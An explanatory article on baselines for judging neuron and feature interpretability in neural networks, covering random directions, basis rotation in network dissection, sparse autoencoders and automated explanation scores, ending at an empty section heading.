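# Random directions and untrained networks as baselines for unit interpretability

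## What a baseline for unit interpretability tests

Neural network interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute, in terms a person can follow. Researchers often study one part at a time. They pick a neuron, gather the images or sentences that activate it most, and label it with a theme that most of them share, such as dog faces or legal citations. A neuron counts as interpretable if it gets a convincing label this way, and the same criterion applies to "features" that researchers extract from the network by other means.

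Researchers use baselines to judge how informative such a label is. A baseline is the result of applying the same interpretability procedure to a case that lacks the claimed cause, such as an arbitrary mixture of neurons instead of a single neuron, or a network with random weights instead of a trained one. The comparison is needed because photographs and prose are full of themes before any network processes them, and people can usually find some description that fits a handful of similar examples. If the baseline scores about as well as the real case, the score is no evidence that the claimed cause mattered.

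### Units, directions and bases

A network transforms its input in a series of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers. A unit is one neuron of a layer or, in the convolutional layers of a vision network, one channel. Its activation is the number that it outputs for a given input. (A channel outputs a whole map of numbers, one per image position, which researchers often average into one.) A layer with N units thus places every input at a point in an N-dimensional activation space. Here is an invented layer with three units, and its activations for four pictures:

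| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score on the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Front of a car | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Truck | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Tree | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4.0 |

The top-activating examples of a unit are the inputs from a dataset on which its activation is highest. The top two for unit 1 are a cat face and the front of a car, so a researcher has trouble naming the unit. Real networks contain such units, which researchers call polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and describes another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

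A direction is a vector of length one in activation space, and an input's score on it is the dot product of the vector with the layer's activations for that input. The front of the car scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 on the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The truck has the next highest score, so "vehicles" would be a natural label for this direction, although no unit in the layer has the two vehicles as its two highest-scoring inputs.

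Each unit is also a direction. Units 1, 2 and 3 correspond to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which together form the natural basis. Any other three perpendicular directions locate the four pictures just as exactly. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0), (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are a rotation of the natural basis. Whether the natural basis deserves special attention depends partly on the architecture. Many layers apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the natural basis a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats its directions differently from others. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum of vectors that the network's layers read from and add to, has no such step. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found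 the residual stream's natural directions no more interpretable than random ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the useful directions need not coincide with units, someone has to search for them. There may also be more of them than units. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works as long as only a few features are present at a time. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for this search. It is a small separate network that a researcher trains on the recorded activations of one layer, and it computes two things:

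z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the layer's list of activations. The encoder, with weights E and bias b, turns x into a much longer list z, whose elements are the latents. The function f sets most latents to zero; it may be a ReLU or a rule that keeps only the k largest values. The decoder, with weights D and bias c, turns z into x̂, a reconstruction of x. Each latent has its own decoder vector (a column of D), and x̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus c.

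In the three-unit layer, a latent with encoder vector (4, 3, 0), bias −20 and a ReLU computes 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 − 20 = 5 for the front of the car. The sum is 0 for the cat and the truck, and −5 for the tree, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the latent fires only for the front of the car. If its decoder vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and c is zero, it contributes 5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (4, 3, 0), which reconstructs the layer's activations for that picture perfectly. The encoder vector determines when the latent fires and the decoder vector determines what it adds, and a baseline can randomize either.

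Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, in the standard version

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the sum penalizes latent activity, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons this way, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. The loss does not measure whether a latent means anything to a person. It is a hypothesis about networks that sparse reconstruction will lead to meaningful directions, and researchers need another measurement to check it.

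### How researchers score a label

Human inspection can be more rigorous than a glance at a unit's top examples. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes a test by Zimmermann and colleagues in which a participant sees nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it least, then picks which of two new images also excites it strongly. The unit's score is the percentage of participants who choose correctly, and guessing gives 50%. The whole experiment cost about $12,000, which is one reason to automate the measurement.

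Vision researchers can also use images in which people have already outlined and named the objects, parts and textures. Network dissection, the best-known method of this kind, thresholds a unit's activation map and counts the unit as a concept detector if the active area overlaps a labelled concept by more than a set amount. Thresholding discards the difference between weak and strong activations above the cut-off. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) criticises explanation methods that reduce activations to on or off for this reason, and proposes testing a description by how well it predicts a neuron's activation on new images.

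That test came from work on language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and then score it by simulation. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE latents, and their protocol shows the steps:

1. Run the network on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and record the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
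2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations and give five of them to GPT-4, which proposes an explanation.
3. Give a second model, GPT-3.5, the explanation together with five other highly activating fragments and five random ones, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations. The correlation is the automated interpretability score.

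A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The choice of fragments in step 3 greatly affects the score. Cunningham and colleagues got much lower scores with random fragments alone, partly because a rare latent hardly fires in such a small sample. In its announcement of the original work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also warned that an explanation only describes a correlation and may fail on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter check to the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained, and found that even these explanations were far from faithful to when the neurons fire.

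Simulation is expensive because the model must predict a value for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with yes-or-no questions that cost at least five times less. For a detection score, a language model reads the explanation and a set of passages, and judges which passages activate the latent at any token. For a fuzzing score, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the latent activates on them. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both, because an explanation that names the right tokens but misses the context they must appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. They also had people rate 81 explanations. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so on this comparison the cheaper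 scores agree with people about as well as simulation does, or better.

Researchers often summarize such yes-or-no judgments as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the model gives two activating passages confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-activating passages 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1.0. Guessing gives 0.5, which would be a respectable simulation score, so numbers from different scores can't be compared directly.

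### Four claims and the baseline for each

These scores measure how well a description fits a pattern of activation, but not where the pattern came from. A researcher who calls a unit interpretable may be making any of four further claims, and each needs its own baseline.

| Claim | Baseline | Held fixed | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit's axis is special | Random directions, or a rotated basis | The trained network, its activations on every input, the scoring | The match between directions and single units |
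| Training produced the structure | An untrained network | The architecture, the inputs, the method of finding and scoring features | What the weights had learned |
| The dictionary learned the feature | A sparse autoencoder with a random dictionary | The trained network, its activations, the number of latents, the scoring | The learned decoder vectors, or the learned encoder vectors |
| The scorer can fail at all | Inputs with their consistent structure removed | The trained weights, the autoencoder's training procedure, the explaining and scoring models | Any stable link between an input and its activations |

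Researchers typically make a random direction by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector to length one. The comparison between units and random directions goes back to 2013, when the images that most activated random directions in vision networks proved about as coherent as those that most activated single units. A rotation replaces the whole natural basis at once, and the new directions together carry all the information the units did, so any drop in the number of labelled directions must come from the change of axes.

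An "untrained" network can mean several things, some of which keep some of what training produced. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights from before the first training step, weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, and a version of the redrawn weights that keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input). Redrawn weights preserve the scale of each trained matrix. Keeping the embeddings preserves much more, since related words may still have related vectors.

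Random dictionaries are also only partly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) froze either the decoder or the encoder vectors at random values and trained the rest of the autoencoder as usual. A good score with a frozen decoder therefore shows what a trained encoder can do with arbitrary directions, not that nothing was learned.

To test the scorer, Heap and colleagues kept the trained transformer but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred. The same word never has the same vector twice, so no explanation in terms of words should predict anything, and a sound score should fall to chance. Paulo and colleagues used a simpler check, scoring random explanations, which leaves the latents and passages unchanged and removes only the match between a latent and its explanation.

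In each case, the baseline must also get the same amount of searching as the units being tested. Bills and colleagues started from random directions and repeatedly adjusted them to raise their explanation scores. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), these directions averaged 0.718 in a layer whose neurons averaged 0.147. The neurons were not tuned, so at least part of that gap comes from the tuning rather than the axes.

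Passing one of these tests does not show that a result would pass the others, as an experiment by Klindt and colleagues illustrates. They took an early layer of an image classifier and compared its 256 units with 256 directions from K-means, an algorithm that groups similar activation patterns into clusters. Their index of interpretability was the average visual similarity of a direction's top five images. The cluster directions scored higher than the units, both in the trained classifier and in untrained versions of their models. The comparison is good evidence that single units are not the most coherent directions in the layer. It does not show whether training created the coherence of the clusters, because they have the same advantage without training. Answering that question would require comparing the trained clusters with the untrained ones on the same index.

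A scorer can also pass a test of its own validity without showing whether training affects interpretability. Heap and colleagues found that the fuzzing score dropped to near chance on noise embeddings but was often similar for trained and randomly initialized transformers.

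## Comparing units with random directions

If the theme in a unit's top-activating examples comes from the unit itself, an arbitrary mixture of the layer's units should produce a weaker theme, or none. Random directions supply such mixtures. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Run the network on inputs that it did not see during training, and record the layer's activations for each.
2. Draw a number of random directions and compute every input's score on each of them.
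3. Collect the top ten or so inputs for each random direction, and as many for each unit in a random sample.
4. Shuffle the groups, hide which is which, and have people or a language model judge whether each group has a theme.

Including some randomly chosen groups of inputs helps, because ten questions from the same website may share a topic regardless of what the network does. The random groups show how often that happens.

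### Drawing a direction

Rescaling a vector of normally distributed coordinates makes every direction equally likely, because the joint density of the coordinates depends only on the vector's length. In a layer of N units, each coordinate has a typical size of 1/√N. For 768 units that is 0.036, and even the unit closest to a random direction usually has a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.12. A random direction with coherent top examples is therefore very unlikely to be closely aligned with any single unit.

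Activations usually vary far more along some directions than along others, and the uniform rule does not account for this. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations, the variance of the inputs' scores on a direction v is vᵀΣv. A researcher can make high-variance directions more likely to be drawn by multiplying the normally distributed random vector by the square root of Σ before rescaling it. Suppose a two-unit layer has variance 9 on one unit, variance 1 on the other and no correlation between them. The variance of the scores then averages 5 for uniformly drawn directions and 7 for covariance-matched directions.

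The choice of distribution for random directions can change a conclusion, at least in a related kind of experiment. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, researchers push the model's activations along a direction and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. The errors that sparse autoencoders make in reconstructing activations had seemed to change these probabilities far more than random perturbations should, but their effect was no longer abnormally high against an improved baseline. The paper's baselines include covariance-matched random vectors and differences between real activations, and they do not all affect the model equally. Describing a baseline as a "random direction" is therefore incomplete without its distribution.

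Subtracting the mean of the activations matters less, because it shifts every input's score on a direction by the same amount and leaves the top ten inputs unchanged. It does matter if the researcher then sets negative scores to zero, as some of the experiments below do.

### The 2013 experiment on image classifiers

The comparison dates from a 2013 paper on vision networks. Researchers at the time commonly interpreted a unit by looking for the images that maximized its activation. In symbols, if φ(x) is the layer's list of activations for image x, and I is a set of held-out images, they inspected images at or near

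x′ = arg max over x in I of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

Here eᵢ is the natural basis vector for unit i, so ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ is just that unit's activation. The 2013 experiment replaced eᵢ with a random vector v and left everything else alone:

x′ = arg max over x in I of ⟨φ(x), v⟩

The researchers tried this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, using the test set as I. They then tried it on AlexNet, a much larger classifier of photographs, using images from its validation set. For each network, they printed rows of top-scoring images, each row with a caption.

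| Network | Captions for single units | Captions for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Lower round stroke; upper round stroke or lower straight stroke; left, upper round stroke; diagonal straight stroke | Upper straight stroke or lower round stroke; lower left loop; round top stroke; right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | White flowers; postures; round, spiky flowers; round green or yellow objects | White, spread flowers; white dogs; spread shapes; dogs with brown heads |

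It would be hard to tell from the captions alone which describe units and which describe random directions. Even the awkward captions don't help, because one MNIST unit and one random direction each needed an "or". The paper concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting what a layer represents, and that the semantic information seems to lie in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. This challenged the idea that networks separate the factors of variation in their inputs and assign them to different coordinates.

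Sixteen rows of pictures are weak evidence. The people who wrote the captions knew which rows came from units. The paper gives no score for how coherent a row is, and no count of the units and directions that produced no theme. The rows show that a random direction can have top examples as easy to caption as a unit's, but not that this happens as often for random directions as for units, so a moderate advantage for units could have gone unnoticed.

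### Why almost any direction can look coherent

An invented example shows how random directions can do so well. Suppose a layer has two units, and 1,000 photographs form ten clusters in its activation space. Each cluster contains 100 photographs of a different kind of object. The cluster centres lie on a circle of radius 10 around the origin, at 0°, 36°, 72° and so on, and every photograph is within 0.1 of its cluster's centre.

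For a direction that points at 10°, the nearest centre, at 0°, scores 10 × cos 10° = 9.85, and the next nearest, at 36°, scores 10 × cos 26° = 8.99. A photograph's score differs from its centre's by at most 0.1, so all 100 photographs in the cluster at 0° outrank all the others, and the top ten show a single kind of object. The top ten can mix two kinds only if the direction falls within about 1.9° of the midpoint between neighbouring clusters. Such directions make up about 10% of the circle, and the other 90% all have perfectly coherent top examples.

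The units have no advantage here. Unit 1 points at 0°, directly at a cluster, so it would look like a perfect detector of whatever that cluster contains. Unit 2 points at 90°, halfway between the clusters at 72° and 108°, so its top ten can contain both kinds of object and it would look polysemantic. Both results depend on where the clusters happen to lie, and rotating the whole circle of clusters by 18° would reverse the units' roles. The same reasoning applies to layers with many units as long as the clusters are small compared with the distances between them, because projecting onto a random direction shrinks cluster sizes and distances by the same factor on average.

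Coherent top examples therefore show that similar inputs lie close together in the layer, which is a useful fact about the layer, not about any one direction. A better test is whether a label predicts the whole range of scores, as it would if it captured what the direction measures. In the example, suppose the cluster at 0° contains dogs. The label "dogs" picks out the top 100 photographs on the 10° direction perfectly, but it does not explain why the cluster at 36° scores 8.99 while the one at 180° scores −9.85.

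A cluster that lies farther from the origin than the others also projects most strongly onto a larger share of random directions. If the dogs lay at a distance of 20 from the origin and the other nine clusters stayed at 10, dogs would rank first for about a third of all directions instead of a tenth, and a researcher who sampled many directions would keep finding dog detectors.

If clusters produce the coherence, directions aimed at clusters should do especially well. Klindt and colleagues used K-means to find such directions, and their top images were more similar to each other than those of single units. They were also more similar than the top images of directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions of high variance, by independent component analysis (ICA), which finds statistically independent components, and by a sparse autoencoder. Using 128, 256 or 512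 clusters made no difference. The advantage over units was largest when Klindt and colleagues judged similarity by colour and shrank for more abstract kinds of similarity, which fits a layer in which images that look alike are close together. The results also mean that beating uniformly random directions is a fairly easy test for a unit, since other directions that don't depend on the natural basis are harder to beat.

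### Counting patterns in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used blinded annotators and a count to compare units with random directions. BERT is a Google language model that turns a sentence into vectors. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer gives for a special token at the start. The 624,712 sentences came from four sources: questions from the website Quora, question-answering passages drawn from Wikipedia, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels.

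The project began as a search for meaningful neurons, but the pattern that neuron 221 appeared to represent changed with the text collection. Its top Quora sentences all asked about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher using only one of these collections would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the label would have depended on the collection. Across the four sources, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns.

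In the controlled comparison, annotators saw ten sentences at a time: the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Two people judged each set.

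| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators split | Neither found one | Mean sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.05 |

Annotators found patterns far more often in top-activating sentences than in those of the bottom row, and the patterns covered more of the ten sentences. This rules out the simplest explanation, that people see patterns in any ten sentences. But the results for random directions were as good as those for neurons.

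With only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for neurons. The two groups also had different mixes of sources. Two thirds of the random directions and about half of the neurons came from the Quora and question-answering sets, and patterns were least common in the novels. Weighting the four sources equally gives 78% for neurons and 79% for random directions, so the mix does not explain the tie.

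Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to what they call local semantic coherence, where sentences with similar content have neighbouring vectors, as in the cluster example. To test this, they compared each top-activating sentence's distances to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space with its distances to the other top-activating sentences. If a pattern comes from a local cluster, the top ten sentences should be near neighbours of one another, and the two distributions should overlap. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one (p = 0.0004). The difference is as predicted, but it was not significant at the 5% level for either Wikipedia source alone. Both overlaps are also very low, so they are better evidence that local clusters contribute to the patterns than that clusters explain nearly all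 of them.

Local coherence explains why there is a pattern at all. To explain why the pattern changes between sources, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so a simple linear classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. The same direction therefore points toward different clusters in each source.

Outliers also affected the results. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places across the 768 neurons, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Annotators repeatedly saw the same sentences with nested quotation marks. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences, so outliers can't fully explain it.

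The paper also has evidence that neurons track something beyond local clusters. The researchers divided each source's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single source, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In 1.6% of pairs, the frequency moved steadily in the same direction in all four sources, which is far more than expected if the trends arose by chance independently in each source. However, the paper reports these rates only for neurons. These figures therefore don't show that the neurons' axes are special, because a random direction is a mixture of all the neurons and may well show steady trends too.

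There is reason to expect a tie between neurons and random directions in this layer, because its "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's residual stream, which has no privileged basis. A transformer's MLP sublayers do have one, so their neurons might behave differently, but the BERT experiment did not test them.

### What a tie implies

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites evidence that individual neurons do not seem more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, along with reports of polysemantic neurons. These findings do not show that the layer has more features than dimensions. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a layer can have perpendicular feature directions and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions are rotated away from the natural basis. Their definition of superposition therefore requires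 overlapping feature directions and a decoder that can still recover each feature from the mixture, without reference to neurons.

A tie between units and random directions is also weaker evidence than it first appears because it doesn't show whether any directions are meaningful. It suggests only that if meaningful directions exist, units lie no closer to them than chance would place them. In the cluster example, nearly all directions look equally good and none is meaningful. Settling whether meaningful directions exist requires comparing directions found by search with both units and random directions, using a score that covers more than the top examples.

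### Automated scores in GPT-2 and Pythia

In an early attempt, OpenAI tuned directions in GPT-2 XL. The tuning works because, when the simulator's predictions are held fixed, their correlation with a direction's activations is a smooth function of the direction. Atkinson and Feucht note that the average score of the tuned directions is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons. This is good evidence that the layer contains well-explained directions away from its axes, but it does not show how neurons compare with untuned directions.

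A 2023 project made that comparison on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and produced two reports. The first, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, used OpenAI's method to score between 40 and 150 features of each type. In an MLP layer, SAE latents scored higher than both neurons and random directions. Roughly the first 30 of 2,048 PCA directions were highly interpretable, and the rest were no better than neurons.

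This comparison may be unfair to random directions because an SAE latent has a bias, almost always negative, and a ReLU, which together silence it on weakly matching inputs. A raw direction has neither, so latents might score better because their activations are cleaner rather than because of their directions. The project tested this by removing the bias from the latents, and the learned directions still scored better than neurons and random directions. Adding a comparable bias and a ReLU to random directions did not noticeably improve their main score. The advantage therefore seems to come from the learned directions themselves.

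In the first results for the residual stream, the natural basis scored clearly higher than random directions and as high as the SAE latents. This was confusing because there is little reason to expect the residual stream's own coordinates to be special. The cause was the main score, "top-and-random", which computes a single correlation over the highly activating and the random fragments together. Some residual-stream coordinates stay high throughout a fragment, for example in text that consists mostly of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" can then get a high correlation just by separating the high fragments from the random ones.

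Suppose a coordinate's activations are 8, 9, 8, 9 in a top fragment and 0, 1, 0, 1 in a random one. A simulator that predicts 10 for every token in the top fragment and 0 for every token in the random one gets a correlation of 0.99 across the two fragments, even though it predicts none of the variation within either.

When the project scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, SAE latents beat all the baselines on both. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) describes a related weakness of top-and-random scoring. It penalizes predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high, so it tends to accept overly broad explanations. Using random fragments alone avoids this and tests the explanation on ordinary text, but a rare feature seldom activates on them, so even a good explanation has little to predict.

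The second report, by Cunningham and colleagues, used 150 features of each type in every layer of the residual stream. It set negative activations to zero for random directions and the natural basis, to match the non-negative latents. On top-and-random scoring, SAE latents did far better than the other directions in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA had caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer the latents were barely ahead. The latents also led on random fragments alone, most clearly in the early layers. Since latents fire less often than the other directions, random-only scoring probably understates their lead.

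Individual scores vary widely, so such comparisons need many features. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Someone who sampled only five latents and five random directions could easily be wrong about which group scores higher on average.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for why random directions scored poorly. If the value along a direction adds up many small, unrelated contributions, it tends towards a normal distribution, with few extreme values. If the direction follows one rare feature, the value should be near zero most of the time and occasionally very high. Interpretability scores were weakly correlated with this kind of lopsidedness, at around 0.2. ICA, which searches for directions whose values are far from normally distributed, was the best of the alternatives to the SAE.

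The reports disagree about the natural basis, since Cunningham and colleagues found its directions no better than random ones. They mention a suspicion that the usual way of training transformers leaves some trace of the residual stream's own coordinates. The two reports may conflict less than it seems. The other report found an advantage for the coordinates in one layer, and attributed much of the high score to activity that stays elevated across a whole fragment. Some coordinates do have this property, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats each token. Cunningham and colleagues state their conclusion while discussing scores on random fragments, where such activity counts for much less.

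## Rotating a layer's basis and recounting its concept detectors

In the comparisons with random directions, people or language models judged whether a few top examples shared a theme. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead counted how many named visual concepts a layer's units detect, rotated the layer's basis, and counted again. The count fell by 80%, which was strong evidence against the 2013 claim that units are no easier to interpret than random directions.

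### How network dissection labels a unit

Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections of labelled images into Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset". It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels at once, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

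The method treats each unit as a crude program for outlining one concept, and grades the outline:

1. Run the network on every image in Broden and record the unit's activation map, which has one value per image position.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. Each unit has its own threshold, so units with generally large activations have no advantage.
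3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T are the unit's mask, M.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels L that carry a concept's label, and compute their intersection over union (IoU).
5. Repeat this for every concept. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

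The formula in step 4 is

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The numerator counts the pixels in both the mask and the concept, and the denominator counts those in at least one. Both counts cover all images that have some label from the concept's category, so images without texture labels don't affect the score for a texture.

Suppose a unit's mask has 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 600, and they share 62. The union has 1,000 + 600 − 62 = 1,538 pixels, so the IoU is 62/1,538 = 0.0403, and the unit just passes. With 61 shared pixels, the IoU would be 61/1,539 = 0.0396, and the unit would fail.

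This cut-off is lenient, since only 62 of the mask's 1,000 pixels lie inside the concept, but it is still far above chance. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the total, the concept covers 0.3% of the total, so a mask placed at random would share only about three pixels with it. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

A layer's overall score, its number of unique detectors, is the number of different concepts that at least one of its units detects. Ten units that all detect dogs add only one to this score.

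The 0.5% threshold affects which labels units get. If a colour covers 20% of all pixels, its IoU with such a small mask can't exceed about 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if the whole mask has that colour. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that more units got generic labels, such as colours, at looser thresholds. At the standard threshold, one unit detected horses and another detected paintings, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was "brown". A network dissection label therefore describes only a unit's strongest activations.

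Bau and colleagues also checked the automatic labels against human judgement, using units that people had been able to interpret. Raters saw 15 image patches per unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In conv5, AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The automatic labels are fairly good in conv5, the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated.

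### Rotating two units by hand

Here are the activations of an invented two-unit layer at six image positions. The rotation replaces the unit axes with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lamp | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | −8.0 |
| Second lamp | 8 | 0 | 4.8 | −6.4 |
| First patch of grass | 0 | 7 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
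| Second patch of grass | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Wall | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each axis's mask is the two positions where its value is highest, and the cut-off for a detector is an IoU of 0.5. Unit 1's mask contains exactly the two lamps and unit 2's contains exactly the two patches of grass, so both have an IoU of 1 and the layer has two unique detectors.

The mask of rotated axis 1 contains the first lamp and the first patch of grass. The mask and the lamps overlap at one position and together cover three, so their IoU is 0.33. The IoU with grass is the same, so this axis detects neither. Rotated axis 2 still picks out the grass perfectly, because its activations at the lamps are now strongly negative. The rotation reduced the number of unique detectors from two to one.

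The rotation loses no information, since reversing it recovers the original activations. For the first lamp, 0.6 × 6.0 − 0.8 × (−8.0) = 10 and 0.8 × 6.0 + 0.6 × (−8.0) = 0. The rotation also preserves the distances between positions.

### The experiment on AlexNet

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses about why interpretable units exist:

- **Hypothesis 1:** Most directions in a layer's activation space correspond to some interpretable concept. Units are interpretable only because they are directions like any other.
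- **Hypothesis 2:** Interpretable directions are unusual, and training converges to a special basis that lines them up with units.

"Network Dissection" (2017) considers two explanations for why individual units detect concepts. The first is that most directions in a layer's representation space are interpretable, so the units' axes are not special. The paper takes this as the default because "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) found random directions as interpretable as individual units. This explanation predicts that rotating the basis will change which concepts the axes detect, but not how many. The second explanation is that training aligns the axes with concepts, which predicts that the number will fall after a rotation.

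Bau and colleagues tested the 256 units of conv5 in a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They drew a rotation matrix Q uniformly at random from all rotations of the 256-dimensional space and applied it to the layer's output f(x) for each image x, giving Qf(x). The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original.

They also tried partial rotations, Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of separate rotations in 128 perpendicular planes, and raising Q to the power α multiplies each plane's angle by α. For example, a 60° turn becomes a 30° turn at α = 0.5. Moderate rotations also reduced the number of detectors, and larger ones reduced it further.

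One might object that a rotated layer is simply a worse layer. A short proof rules this out. Let g be the rest of the network, so that the full network computes g(f(x)). Define a new network top, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), that first undoes the rotation. Since QᵀQ is the identity matrix,

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The rotated layer therefore supports the same predictions as the original. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ordinary training can learn to use the rotated features almost as well. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the later ones from scratch, once on the original features and once on randomly rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

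Zhou and colleagues also rotated two AlexNets ten times each, one trained on scenes and the other on objects. The number of detectors fell significantly in both. It fell further in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

### Why the verdict differs from 2013

The 2013 researchers tested whether a direction's top images resemble each other. Bau and colleagues tested whether a direction's strongest activations fall on one named concept throughout a dataset. Random directions can do well on the first test and badly on the second. In Zhou and colleagues' example from the rotated layer, the top image patches for the layer's best head detector look highly consistent, but its IoU is lower than that of the best single unit.

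The 2013 researchers looked at a single row of images for each direction. Network dissection goes much further down the ranking, to the top 0.5% of all positions. Broden has at least 59,250 images, the number in which the average colour appears, so these positions cover the same area as at least 300 or so whole images. Network dissection also requires the activation to be in the right part of the image, and it penalizes a direction for every instance of the concept that it misses.

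The two results are compatible because clusters of similar images can make a random direction's top ten images coherent without making its top 0.5% of positions coherent. Training data is unlikely to be the main reason the results differ, since the object-trained AlexNet also lost detectors when its basis was rotated.

### What the 80% fall leaves open

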